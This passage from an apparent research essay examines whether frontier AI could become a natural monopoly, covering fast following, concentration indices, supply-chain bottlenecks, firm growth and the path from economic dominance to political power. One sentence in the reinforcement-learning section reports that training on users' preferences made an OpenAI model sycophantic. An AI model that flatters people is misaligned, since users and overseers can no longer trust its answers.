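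The factory comparison is weaker for AI. A developer with more customers needs more chips, but it can run copies of its existing model on them, whereas an entrant needs both chips and its own model. The $1 billion also covers only the training run. By the estimate mentioned earlier, final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the research behind a $1 billion run could cost several billion more. Goldstein and Salib attribute the frontier developers' losses largely to spending on research, development and growth. But a company has to keep paying for research to stay at the frontier, so its fixed cost is much higher than the price of one run.

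#### Fast following

Goldstein and Salib's most important argument is that an entrant does not have to match the frontier. It can instead rely on fast following, which means matching a leader's product soon after release at a fraction of the leader's cost. They give two reasons why this should remain possible.

One is that training keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. They imagine a 19th-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track fell that fast. A few years after the first company built its line, a competitor could build another for much less and undercut it. The second line would still be wasteful in a sense, but the waste would halve every eight months until it hardly mattered. Their claim is therefore that the formal cost condition would have little practical effect even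 if AI met it.

The other reason is that capability follows a power law in training compute, so a developer must spend vastly more to become somewhat better. Suppose that a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have an error only about 12% higher, while a leader that wanted to halve its own error would need about a million times as much compute. Such steeply diminishing returns make it hard for a leader to pull away from rivals by spending more. But customers care about what a model can do, and a small difference in error could decide whether an AI agent finishes a long job or fails partway through.

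Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek V3, which appeared 21 months after GPT-4, outperformed it by a wide margin, and cost just over $5 million to train. Critics have pointed out that the $5 million excludes the research that made the training cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published figure excludes its research too, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about the same price.

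The halving of costs cannot fully explain this success. A $1 billion model would still cost about $600 million to reproduce six months later, and it would take almost three years for the cost to fall to a twentieth. Even at the fastest estimated rate, a tenfold fall each year, the model would cost about $320 million after six months. A company that follows closely and cheaply must also be saving money in other ways. It can accept slightly lower quality, use published methods, hire people who know what works, or train on the answers of a rival's model. Most of these savings depend on what leading developers reveal.

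#### Data, variety and the reward for innovation

Goldstein and Salib think that reinforcement learning has weakened the network effect. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress depends on engineers who can devise good problems and build virtual environments for the model to practise in. Data from users contributes little, and too much of it can do harm. In 2025, OpenAI found that training on users' preferences had made one of its models sycophantic.

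They concede that user data could matter again. A model learning to be an electrician might have to watch jobs by video and direct the person doing them, because nobody can simulate all of the work. They doubt that the volume of such data would be the scarce factor. Even if they are right, the larger developers may keep an advantage, because engineers, environments and the compute for millions of practice attempts cost money. Reinforcement learning removes one reason to expect concentration, but the argument about capital still largely holds.

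They also note that the products differ. Some people find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code while another is better at mathematics. Customers may therefore keep paying for several models even if one is better or cheaper on average. This is a sound argument against monopoly in ordinary use, but it would be weak if one system were far better at everything.

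Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is desirable. A patent rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly, and they draw a similar lesson from the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won a Nobel prize in 2025 for their work on innovation. Companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they can never profit from them. Frontier AI developers can charge high prices for their newest models for a few months, until followers compete those profits away and the leaders have to invent something else. Goldstein and Salib think today's level of concentration may be close to ideal for innovation, and that if a monopoly emerged, the best response might be to do nothing at first.

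That conclusion follows only if more innovation is good and the profits are temporary. Both assumptions fail in the monopoly scenario, where faster research at the frontier turns a small lead into a decisive one. Goldstein and Salib take the danger AI poses to human survival seriously and favour more public control over AI companies, but they treat both issues as separate from market power.

In one sketch of a competitive AI economy, world output grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045, about six times its present level. Four AI companies have automated roughly 6% of the economy and take in $10 trillion of revenue each. Competition has cut their profit margins to 1%, like those of American grocery shops, so each earns $100 billion a year. Together they keep about 0.06% of world output as profit, and nearly all the benefit goes to others.

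Profit in this example depends heavily on the number of suppliers. If one company had the same $40 trillion of revenue and a margin of 50%, it would earn $20 trillion a year, or 3% of world output. (A real monopolist would sell somewhat less at the higher price.) AI can therefore transform the economy without making its developers dominant, as long as customers can switch suppliers.

### Fast following without a release, or with faster progress

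Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue "indefinitely". Their evidence comes from a period when the leaders sold their best models and progress was fairly steady. An intelligence explosion could change both.

If a leader stopped releasing its best model, rivals could no longer copy it. The power law would still hold, and followers could still make their own discoveries, but training gets cheaper for everyone only when better methods spread. In the railway example, the cost of track falls for every company. If it fell only for the company that already had the most track, it would entrench that company's lead. Similarly, a developer's AI might find methods that halve its training costs every two months, while its rivals' costs halve every eight. After eight months, the developer could train a given model for an eighth of what its rivals would pay, and training costs would again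 be a barrier to entry.

A company that kept its best model to itself would also give up sales, so it would have to make money by using the model, for example in research or in other industries. Rivals could make those sales instead, and the public market might look healthy, with several sellers and falling prices, even though the most capable AI was not for sale. A competition authority that looked only at prices and market shares would see no problem.

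Faster progress would weaken fast following even if companies released every model, because a delay of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. Cotra thinks the situation would become especially precarious in an intelligence explosion.

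Either change alone might leave the followers in business for some time, since staff would still move between companies and different teams often have the same idea. A leader that kept its model private while its progress accelerated would be much harder to follow. Goldstein and Salib give good reasons to expect competition if the market keeps working as it has so far, but those reasons are much weaker in the circumstances that would produce a superintelligence monopoly.

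### Customers who need the best model

Fast following also assumes that a slightly older model is good enough. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that many customers will need the newest one. In December 2025 he wondered whether AI would become a vital industry with low profits, like solar power or airlines. His emphasis had changed by 2026, when he wrote Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*. By then coding agents had begun to make a great deal of money, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to dominate the business, and Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up.

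Smith's main example is computer security. If attackers use a capable model to find holes in a bank's software, the bank needs a model at least as good to find them first. Either side would be at a disadvantage with last year's version, so both keep paying for the newest one. Anthropic had recently delayed the general release of a model called Mythos because it was so good at hacking, and planned to use it first to find flaws in critical systems. Smith notes that some people doubt the model's abilities. He expects similar contests in financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising.

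In these markets, a model's value depends on its quality relative to the opponent's. A model six months behind the leader may be excellent for writing letters but nearly worthless for defending a bank against a better one. Cotra makes a related point that armed forces may come to depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI. If adversarial uses become a large part of the market, competition from fast followers will limit prices less than Goldstein and Salib expect.

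Smith worries about extreme inequality, in which a few people control most of the economy's purchasing power and, in the worst case, all the power in the world. He explains how a few companies could earn very high profits, but not why there would be only one. Two developers with equally good models could each sell to banks and trading firms, and they would have to compete on price unless they colluded. He also accepts that Google and the Chinese developers could catch up if progress slows. His duopoly would become a monopoly only if one of the two developers got well ahead of the other.

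### The market in late 2026

The number of frontier developers depends on how strictly one defines "frontier". Smith counted two earlier in the year, Cotra counted three in June, and Goldstein and Salib count three or "maybe" four. The field had not narrowed to one by the end of November. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his weekly newsletter (thezvi, *AI #196*) that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and that early users of Google's Gemini Neon were remarkably positive about it. Meta has had more trouble, and in October Mowshowitz judged in *AI #191* that its new model, Muse Wonder, had been "oversold". The best models from open-weight developers were about four months behind the frontier in the spring.

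Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier has an HHI of 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers has an HHI of 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, which a dozen providers share. This is equivalent to almost nine equal suppliers, and seems to show that the market does not tend towards a single supplier.

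The result depends on which products are counted as one market. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can supply what a bank's security team needs, and they share that business equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for that market is over 3,300. Akimitsu himself warns that an index is misleading when it includes products that customers would not accept as substitutes. The HHI for AI models in general could therefore be low even if a few companies supply all the frontier models, or if one company has a monopoly on the best system.

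AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. According to a report that Goldstein and Salib cite, OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $25 billion in early March 2026, and Anthropic was closing the gap. Smith later thought Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI or soon would. In October, he wrote in Noahpinion's *AI vs. the railroads* that coding agents had made AI revenue accelerate even more than spending over the previous year or so.

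Spending on AI is large enough to compare with investment in the American railways. Fat Tail Daily's investment newsletter *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have told investors to expect more than $760 billion of capital spending. The Columbia University economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American data centres for AI will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.63% of GDP a year, compared with 2.24% for the railways between 1870 and 1890. Smith points out that other sources give much lower figures for AI or higher ones for the railways, and that Van Nieuwerburgh assumes data centres will cost more than their builders expect.

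These sums do not show that AI is a natural monopoly. A company needs more data centres to answer customers' queries as its sales grow, so two companies with half the customers each need about as many in total as one company with all of them. Only the spending on research and training is a fixed cost that each rival must pay again. The total spending still makes entry harder, because few companies can raise that much money.

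Prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable model it released in August 2025. These prices are consistent with Goldstein and Salib's account, although a customer's spending can still rise if agents use far more tokens or the customer always wants the newest model.

Investors seem to have bet on both outcomes. *Of Miracles and Moats*, from the investment newsletter Not Boring, reports that Anthropic went public in the autumn at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It sets out one future in which the company dominates a winner-take-all market and another in which it sells a commodity. At 25 times earnings, that valuation would require profits of $56 billion a year, or $5.6 trillion of revenue at the 1% margin in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, so investors who paid that price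 were expecting higher margins. By late November, Fat Tail Daily reported, the shares were trading below their initial price and chip stocks were about 40% below their June peak.

A financial crash could reduce the number of developers without any of them gaining a technical lead. The data centre companies paid for early construction mostly in cash, but they now borrow heavily, so a slowdown in revenue growth could leave some of them unable to repay. Many American railway companies went bankrupt after the panic of 1873. In the pessimistic case in Not Boring, Anthropic cannot meet its commitments to buy computing power and has to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple. Smith and the technology analyst Azeem Azhar discussed the chance of a bust in a podcast published on 9 November, *Noah Smith and Azeem Azhar discuss the AI boom* (2026), but by Smith's account they reached no firm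 conclusions. A crash that removed two of four developers would leave an oligopoly of two, and the survivors could buy the failed companies' chips cheaply.

### Where there already is a single supplier

The AI industry's suppliers are much more concentrated than the industry itself. Akimitsu measures each stage of the supply chain with the same index, the HHI. The last column of the table converts each of his figures into the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it (10,000 divided by the HHI).

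| Stage | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

Three firms make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data quickly enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one unit, and one firm does close to 90% of it. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. China produces nearly all gallium, a metal that chip makers use. Its producers may compete with one another, but the government can restrict all their exports together.

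Akimitsu argues that these suppliers are dangerous mainly because they could stop supplying. If packaging made up 5% of the cost of a data centre, doubling its price would raise the total by only 5%, but without packaging the data centre would have no AI chips. Competition law cannot do much about this because most of the bottlenecks are in other countries or under state control. He is more hopeful about the minerals, because reserves are less concentrated than refining. Gallium occurs in ordinary aluminium ore, so other countries could produce it if they built the plants.

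ASML's monopoly in lithography gives it no control over what AI does and does not necessarily push AI developers towards monopoly. A sole supplier usually prefers several customers, since a single buyer could bargain its prices down. Chip designers also face new competition. Google makes its own AI chips, and AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia, which has long dominated the market.

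The bottlenecks would favour a single AI supplier if somebody used them to decide who gets chips. A rich developer could reserve most of the available memory and packaging years in advance, leaving too little for its rivals. A government with authority over one of the bottlenecks could use export licences to the same effect. Either method could turn an oligopoly of AI developers into a monopoly, even if the market were large enough to support several. A company that gained its position this way would still depend on the firms that make its chips, and on the governments that can restrict those firms, until it could build or buy its own supply chain.

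## How control of AI could spread to the rest of the economy

A company with the only frontier AI would at first own very little of the economy. Farms, hospitals, ships and factories would still belong to other people, who could keep running them with older software or human staff. To become dominant, the company would have to capture much of what these businesses earn or replace them. It could raise its prices once customers depended on it, buy the firms it trades with, compete with its customers, or reinvest its profits so quickly that its output outgrew everyone else's.

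### Raising prices for dependent customers

Hold-up occurs when a supplier raises its price after a customer has become dependent on it. Carvalho thinks AI companies could do this to firms that have cut their workforces and reorganised around AI, because those firms could not easily go back. He expects it first in industries that rely on repetitive cognitive work, such as accounting, customer support, marketing and consulting. Better robots would expose industries that rely on manual labour to the same risk.

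Suppose an accounting firm replaces staff who cost $6 million a year with an AI service that costs $1 million. If nobody else sells a usable system, the supplier can later raise its price to almost $6 million before rehiring staff becomes cheaper. If a rival sells a slightly worse system for $1 million, and its extra mistakes would cost the firm $500,000 a year, the original supplier can charge only about $1.5 million, plus the firm's cost of switching.

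The next-best AI limits how much a supplier can charge, so a customer with a good alternative has little to fear. In Carvalho's version of hold-up, the leading AI companies collude, leaving customers with only inferior models as alternatives. He thinks collusion might be easy if the government limited the number of leading firms and exempted them from parts of antitrust law.

Customers can also anticipate hold-up and protect themselves by signing long contracts, keeping some trained staff, or designing their systems so they can switch models. These precautions cost money, so a firm may skip them if its competitors do. Rehiring people also gets harder with time. If hardly anyone has trained as an accountant for twenty years, the firm may not find accountants at any price.

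### Buying suppliers and customers

Carvalho expects the leading AI companies and the American government to form a partnership, which he calls the "AI complex". Under pressure to compete with China and revive economic growth, the government would exempt AI companies from restrictions on land use, energy, intellectual property and data, help to finance them, and protect their models from theft. It would favour a few contenders, because it would care more about having the best model than about having many good ones. Carvalho sees an early sign of this in Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure that its backers announced at the White House in January 2025.

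The complex could next absorb a large part of the global economy, which he calls the "AI black hole". A company with government backing can raise money more cheaply, so it can outbid other buyers. For example, a power station that earns $100 million a year indefinitely is worth $1 billion to a buyer who needs a 10% return, but $2 billion to one who needs only 5%. Energy suppliers, chip makers and software firms would also earn more inside the complex, where regulation would be lighter, so their owners would have a reason to sell. The ordinary economy, with its labour and competition laws, would become a shrinking share of the whole.

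Some of this integration has begun. Carvalho mentions that Amazon bought a nuclear-powered data centre for $650 million, that Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a fusion company that had not yet produced any, and that OpenAI wanted to design its own chips. These deals secure inputs for AI companies, which is much less than taking over other industries. A buyer that pays full value for a business gains control of it but doesn't become richer. To profit, it has to make the business worth more than it paid.

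One way an AI monopolist could extend its control is by merging with a monopoly in another market. Suppose it sells AI to a company that is the only seller of some product. Buyers would take 100 units if the product were free and one fewer for each dollar on the price, and neither company has other costs. If the companies are separate, the AI supplier earns the most by charging $50 a unit. The other company adds its own markup, charges $75 and sells 25 units, and together they earn $1,875. If they merge, their best price is $50, at which they sell 50 units and earn $2,500.

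The merger raises profits and lowers the price, so a competition authority would have good reason to approve it. A hundred such mergers could each benefit consumers and still leave one company in control of a hundred industries. Carvalho similarly thinks the transformation could happen step by step, without much political attention.

Carvalho calls the possibility that AGI turns out to be cheap "no AI moat", and thought it more likely after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In that case, the profits might go to companies that build applications on top of the models. During the dot-com boom, investors expected Cisco to make a fortune from internet equipment, but the biggest winners were platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. AI platforms could grow even faster because they would not need to hire many people, and they might eventually buy the model developers. Carvalho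 expects these platforms to have considerable political power but thinks they would probably not absorb the rest of the economy.

### Competing with customers

Instead of buying a business, an AI company could start its own. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks why a company that could copy a skilled worker for any task would ever pay another firm's markup. He imagines Google using copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to set the strategy for every product and handle every negotiation. Patel is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

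A monopolist does not always gain by competing with its customers. In the accounting example, it can charge accountants almost $6 million for AI, or do the accounts itself and charge their clients about the same. Competing is more profitable when the monopolist cannot collect the full value of its AI from customers, perhaps because they refuse to depend on it or because selling the model would help rivals copy it.

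How easy it is to enter a market depends on what the business needs besides intelligence. A software publisher needs little else, but an airline needs aircraft, landing slots and licensed pilots. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) note in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that professional licensing could keep humans in many jobs, and that people may prefer a human judge or therapist. They also mention an experiment in which Anthropic let a model make the key decisions for a small shop. The shop made no profit and some of the model's choices were absurd, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig can imagine a later model doing much better.

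An AI supplier that competed with some of its customers would also alarm the others. A bank that saw its AI supplier open an insurance company would have good reason to look for another supplier, if there was one.

### Why firms stop growing

All of these routes require one firm to run many more businesses than any firm does today. Unit costs often fall as companies grow, but most companies stop growing long before they dominate the economy. Head offices cannot gather and process everything their local managers know, and employees have weaker incentives than owners to improve a business. People are also harder to coordinate in larger groups, since ten people form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

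Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AI could remove most of the costs of coordination. A large company spends money on supervision, audits and internal politics largely because its employees want different things. If all the workers were AGIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, these costs would almost disappear, and the company could grow much bigger. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. He thought some countries might nationalise their productive resources and put them under one AGI to outcompete the others.

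Dai's argument depends on AI workers reliably sharing their employer's aims. It also deals mainly with conflicts of interest, but even a perfectly loyal organisation needs information about local conditions. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never have the knowledge they needed, because it was scattered among millions of people who often could not put it into words. A shopkeeper, for example, may know which customers will come back and where to find spare stock in an emergency. Hayek concluded that the people with this knowledge should make the decisions.

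Brynjolfsson and Hitzig revisit his argument in a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. In their model, a headquarters and N local managers can divide up the ownership of a business. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, they should own the local assets too, because ownership gives them a stronger incentive to invest effort. AI changes this by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can also own. Central ownership is then certain to produce more value if

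λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could realise without headquarters, and K is the number of local operations that headquarters can process. Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can track only 10 cafés, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable to meet the condition. The threshold falls to 2.4 if headquarters can track 50 cafés, and to 1.2 if it can track all 100. AI raises K, so even modest gains from coordination could justify central control.

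Computers had similar effects before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies shops received instructions from a computer system at headquarters on when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers there decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger.

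This evidence supports the prediction of larger firms better than the prediction of one dominant AI company. Walmart grew by using computers, and its computer suppliers did not take over retailing. If AI raises the most efficient size of a firm, the winners could be the banks, retailers and manufacturers that buy it. Their industries would become more concentrated, but the AI supplier would not control any of them unless it had another advantage, such as a better model that it did not sell.

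Some limits on firm size could also remain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI performs worse in rare situations, where data is scarce, and that a local system can react faster than a distant one. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. Patel adds that a company's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide. A firm that absorbed the whole economy would have no competitors or outside prices to reveal its mistakes. But the lack of an outside test would do little to stop a firm from reaching 30% of the economy, since it could still learn from prices in the other 70%.

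### The arithmetic of outgrowing everyone else

A company could also become dominant by reinvesting its profits faster than others. The forum post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* describes a scenario in which everyone gives their money to AI agents told to earn the highest return. The agents whose investments grow fastest have the most to invest in each new opportunity, so they gradually buy or outcompete the others. The post suggests that an AI firm would not become inefficient at any size, because it can copy its managers, and that one conglomerate could end up owning everything.

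The speed of this process depends on how fast a company grows relative to everyone else. If s is the company's share of world output, the odds s/(1 − s) are the ratio of its output to everyone else's. Each year, the odds are multiplied by the company's growth factor divided by everyone else's. If the company triples its output while everyone else grows by 3%, its odds multiply by 3/1.03, or about 2.9. The table starts from a company with 0.05% of world output, about $56 billion a year, and assumes that output elsewhere grows by 3% a year.

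| Company's growth per year | Years to reach 1% | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output triples | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Output doubles | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 30% | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| 10% | 46 | 82 | 116 |

These numbers are illustrative and not a forecast. They also measure value added, which can be much lower than revenue. If a developer has $60 billion of revenue and pays cloud companies $40 billion for computing, it adds at most $20 billion of value. Fast-growing companies sometimes triple their revenue for a year or two, but tripling it every year for seven years would make it over 2,000 times as large.

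The fast case also requires extraordinary growth in the world economy. When a company that triples its output each year reaches half of world output, the world economy is doubling every year. If the company grew by 30% a year instead, the world economy would be growing by about 16.5% a year at the same point. A company could reach half with less overall growth by taking over existing businesses, but then everyone else's output would shrink instead of growing by 3% a year.

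Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth accelerates. If AI and robots can do all the work, more output pays for more of them, which produce still more output, so larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. Suppose two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and follow the same hyperbolic path towards a singularity. The larger bloc's share rises to 67% halfway to its singularity, 86% nine-tenths of the way there, and 98% when a hundredth of the time remains.

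Under these assumptions, a country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the others, because the others could trade among themselves as a bloc with 75%. It would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise could bring the United States to about 70%. The country would then have to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought finds this the most convincing obstacle, partly because the country's own companies would want to sell the technology abroad.

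A company with 0.05% of world output would be too small to rely on accelerating growth alone to outgrow the rest of the world. It would also need AI that nobody else had and enough time to exploit it. Forethought estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought originally estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion. According to a later note, faster growth is more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software. Overall, Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the world.

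A company may be better than a country at keeping its technology secret, because it can more easily coordinate its own sales. A reply to the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that leaks would become rarer once AI did the sensitive work. Physical products would still be hard to protect, because a buyer could take a robot apart to learn how it works. The same reply says that even a small nation with a large head start could outgrow the world, if others didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo.

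#### Concentration without a monopoly

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) describes how ownership could become extremely concentrated even if no company had a monopoly. Today, machines need people to operate them. As rich people invest in more machines, each additional one becomes less useful, so the return on capital falls and wages rise, which limits inequality. If machines could do all the work, this limit would disappear. Without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to people who started rich, saved the most and earned the highest returns.

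High returns would widen the wealth gap faster between investors who reinvest more of their income and those who reinvest less. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 80% of its income while the other reinvests 60%. The first group would take about 72 years to become twice as rich as the second at a 5% return, but about six years at a 100% return.

Trammell and Patel's scenario would produce a class of very rich owners rather than a single controller. It could arise in a competitive AI market, so breaking up the leading developer would not prevent it. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an economist's reply, notes that the argument involves many separate issues, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much returns differ between investors. Wealth would concentrate much more slowly if people remained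 necessary for important work.

### Slow physical tasks

Growth would also be much slower if physical tasks held it back. AI could design a factory in an afternoon, but someone would still have to pour the concrete, wait for it to set and install the machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as about ten times the rate typical of today's leading economies, or roughly 20% to 30% a year. The possible obstacles it examines include hard-to-automate tasks, regulation and people's preference for things made by humans.

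The size of the bottleneck depends on how well AI can substitute for whatever is scarce. In a standard economic formula, output is proportional to labour to the power of two-thirds multiplied by capital to the power of one-third. If AI counts as labour and doubles the workforce while capital stays the same, output rises by 59%. At the other extreme, suppose that every building needs fixed amounts of design and construction, and that design makes up 30% of the cost. If design became free, the same budget would pay for 43% more buildings, and further improvements in design would add nothing.

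Robots would move the economy closer to the first case, but ordinary factories would have to build the first generation. A company that wanted to escape the bottleneck would therefore have to invest heavily in mines, power stations and machine tools. Governments and competitors would notice this investment more easily than a new model inside a data centre.

A bottleneck would also change who earned the income. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own all the oases in a desert. If they keep digging wells, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. Similarly, if some important work still needed people, cheap AI would make those people more valuable, and the share of spending that went to AI would eventually level off or fall. A monopolist could keep its price high by selling less AI, but that would slow the growth of its own output, so it would be hard to both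 charge monopoly prices and outgrow the rest of the world.

### Who would keep the gains

AI could produce enormous gains without making its supplier dominant if the gains went to customers. Forethought imagines American AI systems directing workers in German factories to build robots. A single company selling the AI might charge a monopoly price and keep most of the benefit, but if several companies competed, most of it might go to the factories' German owners. The new robots would also be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

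A monopolist that charges everyone the same price may still leave much of the AI's value with its customers, because many of them will pay less than the AI is worth to them. If the supplier could use its AI to learn each customer's business in detail, it could set individual prices and capture more of that value, although competition from the next-best system would still limit what it could charge. Its profits therefore depend more on how far its AI is ahead of that system than on how good the AI is in absolute terms.

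When customers share in the gains, their output grows too, so a company takes longer to outgrow the rest of the economy. If everyone else grows by 30% a year, a company that triples its output each year needs nine years to reach half of world output, instead of seven. The delay is much longer for a company that grows more slowly. A company that grows by 30% a year needs about 33 years if others grow by 3%, but 95 years if they grow by 20%.

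Profits that do reach the AI company belong to its shareholders. The company could earn a large part of the world's income without making a small group rich if pension funds and small savers owned most of its shares, but share ownership is already very concentrated. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and that the Gini coefficient of public share ownership, which is 0 under perfect equality and 1 if one person owns everything, is well over 0.9. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

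Wider share ownership would not necessarily spread control. A commenter on the forum post about investment agents expects large shareholders to use their influence to squeeze small ones, who could eventually lose everything. Patel worries that AI managers would know almost everything about the business while shareholders would know as little as they do now. Small shareholders might receive dividends from a company that dominated the economy but have almost no say in what it did.

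## How economic dominance could become political power, and what could stop it

A company that earned a third of a country's income would still have to obey that country's laws. The police could arrest its executives, and the legislature could tax its profits or order its break-up. Economic dominance becomes political power only if the company gains control over the people who give such orders, or if the orders can no longer be enforced. Both are difficult while a government depends on millions of people who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could reduce that dependence.

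### Why rulers have needed ordinary people

Kulveit and colleagues think that states' need for labour, taxes and soldiers may give people more influence over institutions, though less visibly, than deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting. This need gives states a reason to keep the population educated, healthy and reasonably content. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the secret police. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they credit states' dependence on their people with much of the growth of inclusive government.

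| Role | What people can do if a ruler mistreats them | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Strike, emigrate or work badly | AI and robots |
| Taxpayers | Evade tax, or demand a say in return for paying | Taxes on the profits of AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse to fire, or join a revolt | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
| Officials | Delay, leak or ignore orders | AI systems that draft, interpret and apply the law |

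These needs would probably not disappear at the same time. AI might replace accountants years before robots could replace infantry, and a ruler who still needed infantry could not treat the soldiers' families too badly.

Carvalho describes the loss of these needs as the end of a mutual dependence between classes. He thinks fear of revolution led elites to share power, and part of that fear was that unrest would stop production. If machines do the work, a general strike would do the owners little harm. AI could also make revolt harder. Carvalho cites research showing that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, which helped quell it.

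He finds even feudalism less extreme, because a lord could not grow his own food and had to protect the peasants who did. In his example, a family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, payroll and purchases. If it converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and ran its household, there would be hardly any transactions to tax. Complete withdrawal seems far-fetched, because few families could make their own computer chips or medicines. A large company with its own mines, factories and power stations could get much closer.

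This dependence could end even without a monopoly, but a monopoly would make matters worse because one controller would own the AI that replaces everyone else's cooperation.

Myerson has a related concern that AI could concentrate global power and undermine vital political institutions unless societies reinforce their local foundations. If the networkers in his account became caretakers, a town might keep its nurses and builders but have fewer residents with the contacts and experience to challenge a distant government or company. Myerson also expects people to invest less in education if employers pay less for human intelligence. His diagnosis is milder than Carvalho's in that society still needs the caretakers, so they can still strike.

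### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state that lives off AI with one that lives off oil. Countries rich in natural resources often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with oil money has less incentive to make its citizens productive because it does not need them to be. The intelligence curse is the same loss of incentive, for companies as well as governments, in an economy where AI does the work.

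Suppose that educating a child costs a state $150,000 and raises the taxes that child will later pay by $400,000 in today's money, so the state gains $250,000. If AI lowers wages so much that the extra taxes come to only $40,000, the state loses $110,000, and a government that cared only about revenue would stop funding schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need people in their armies and ministries and have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

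Oil does not always have this effect, even in dictatorships. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their hold on power. If so, a ruler's wealth matters less than whether the population can threaten him, and automated policing could remove that threat.

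Democracies have handled oil wealth better. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable bureaucracy and little corruption when it found oil. Many rich countries would also start the AI transition with elections and working courts, so Equatorial Guinea's experience is a poor guide to what would happen to them.

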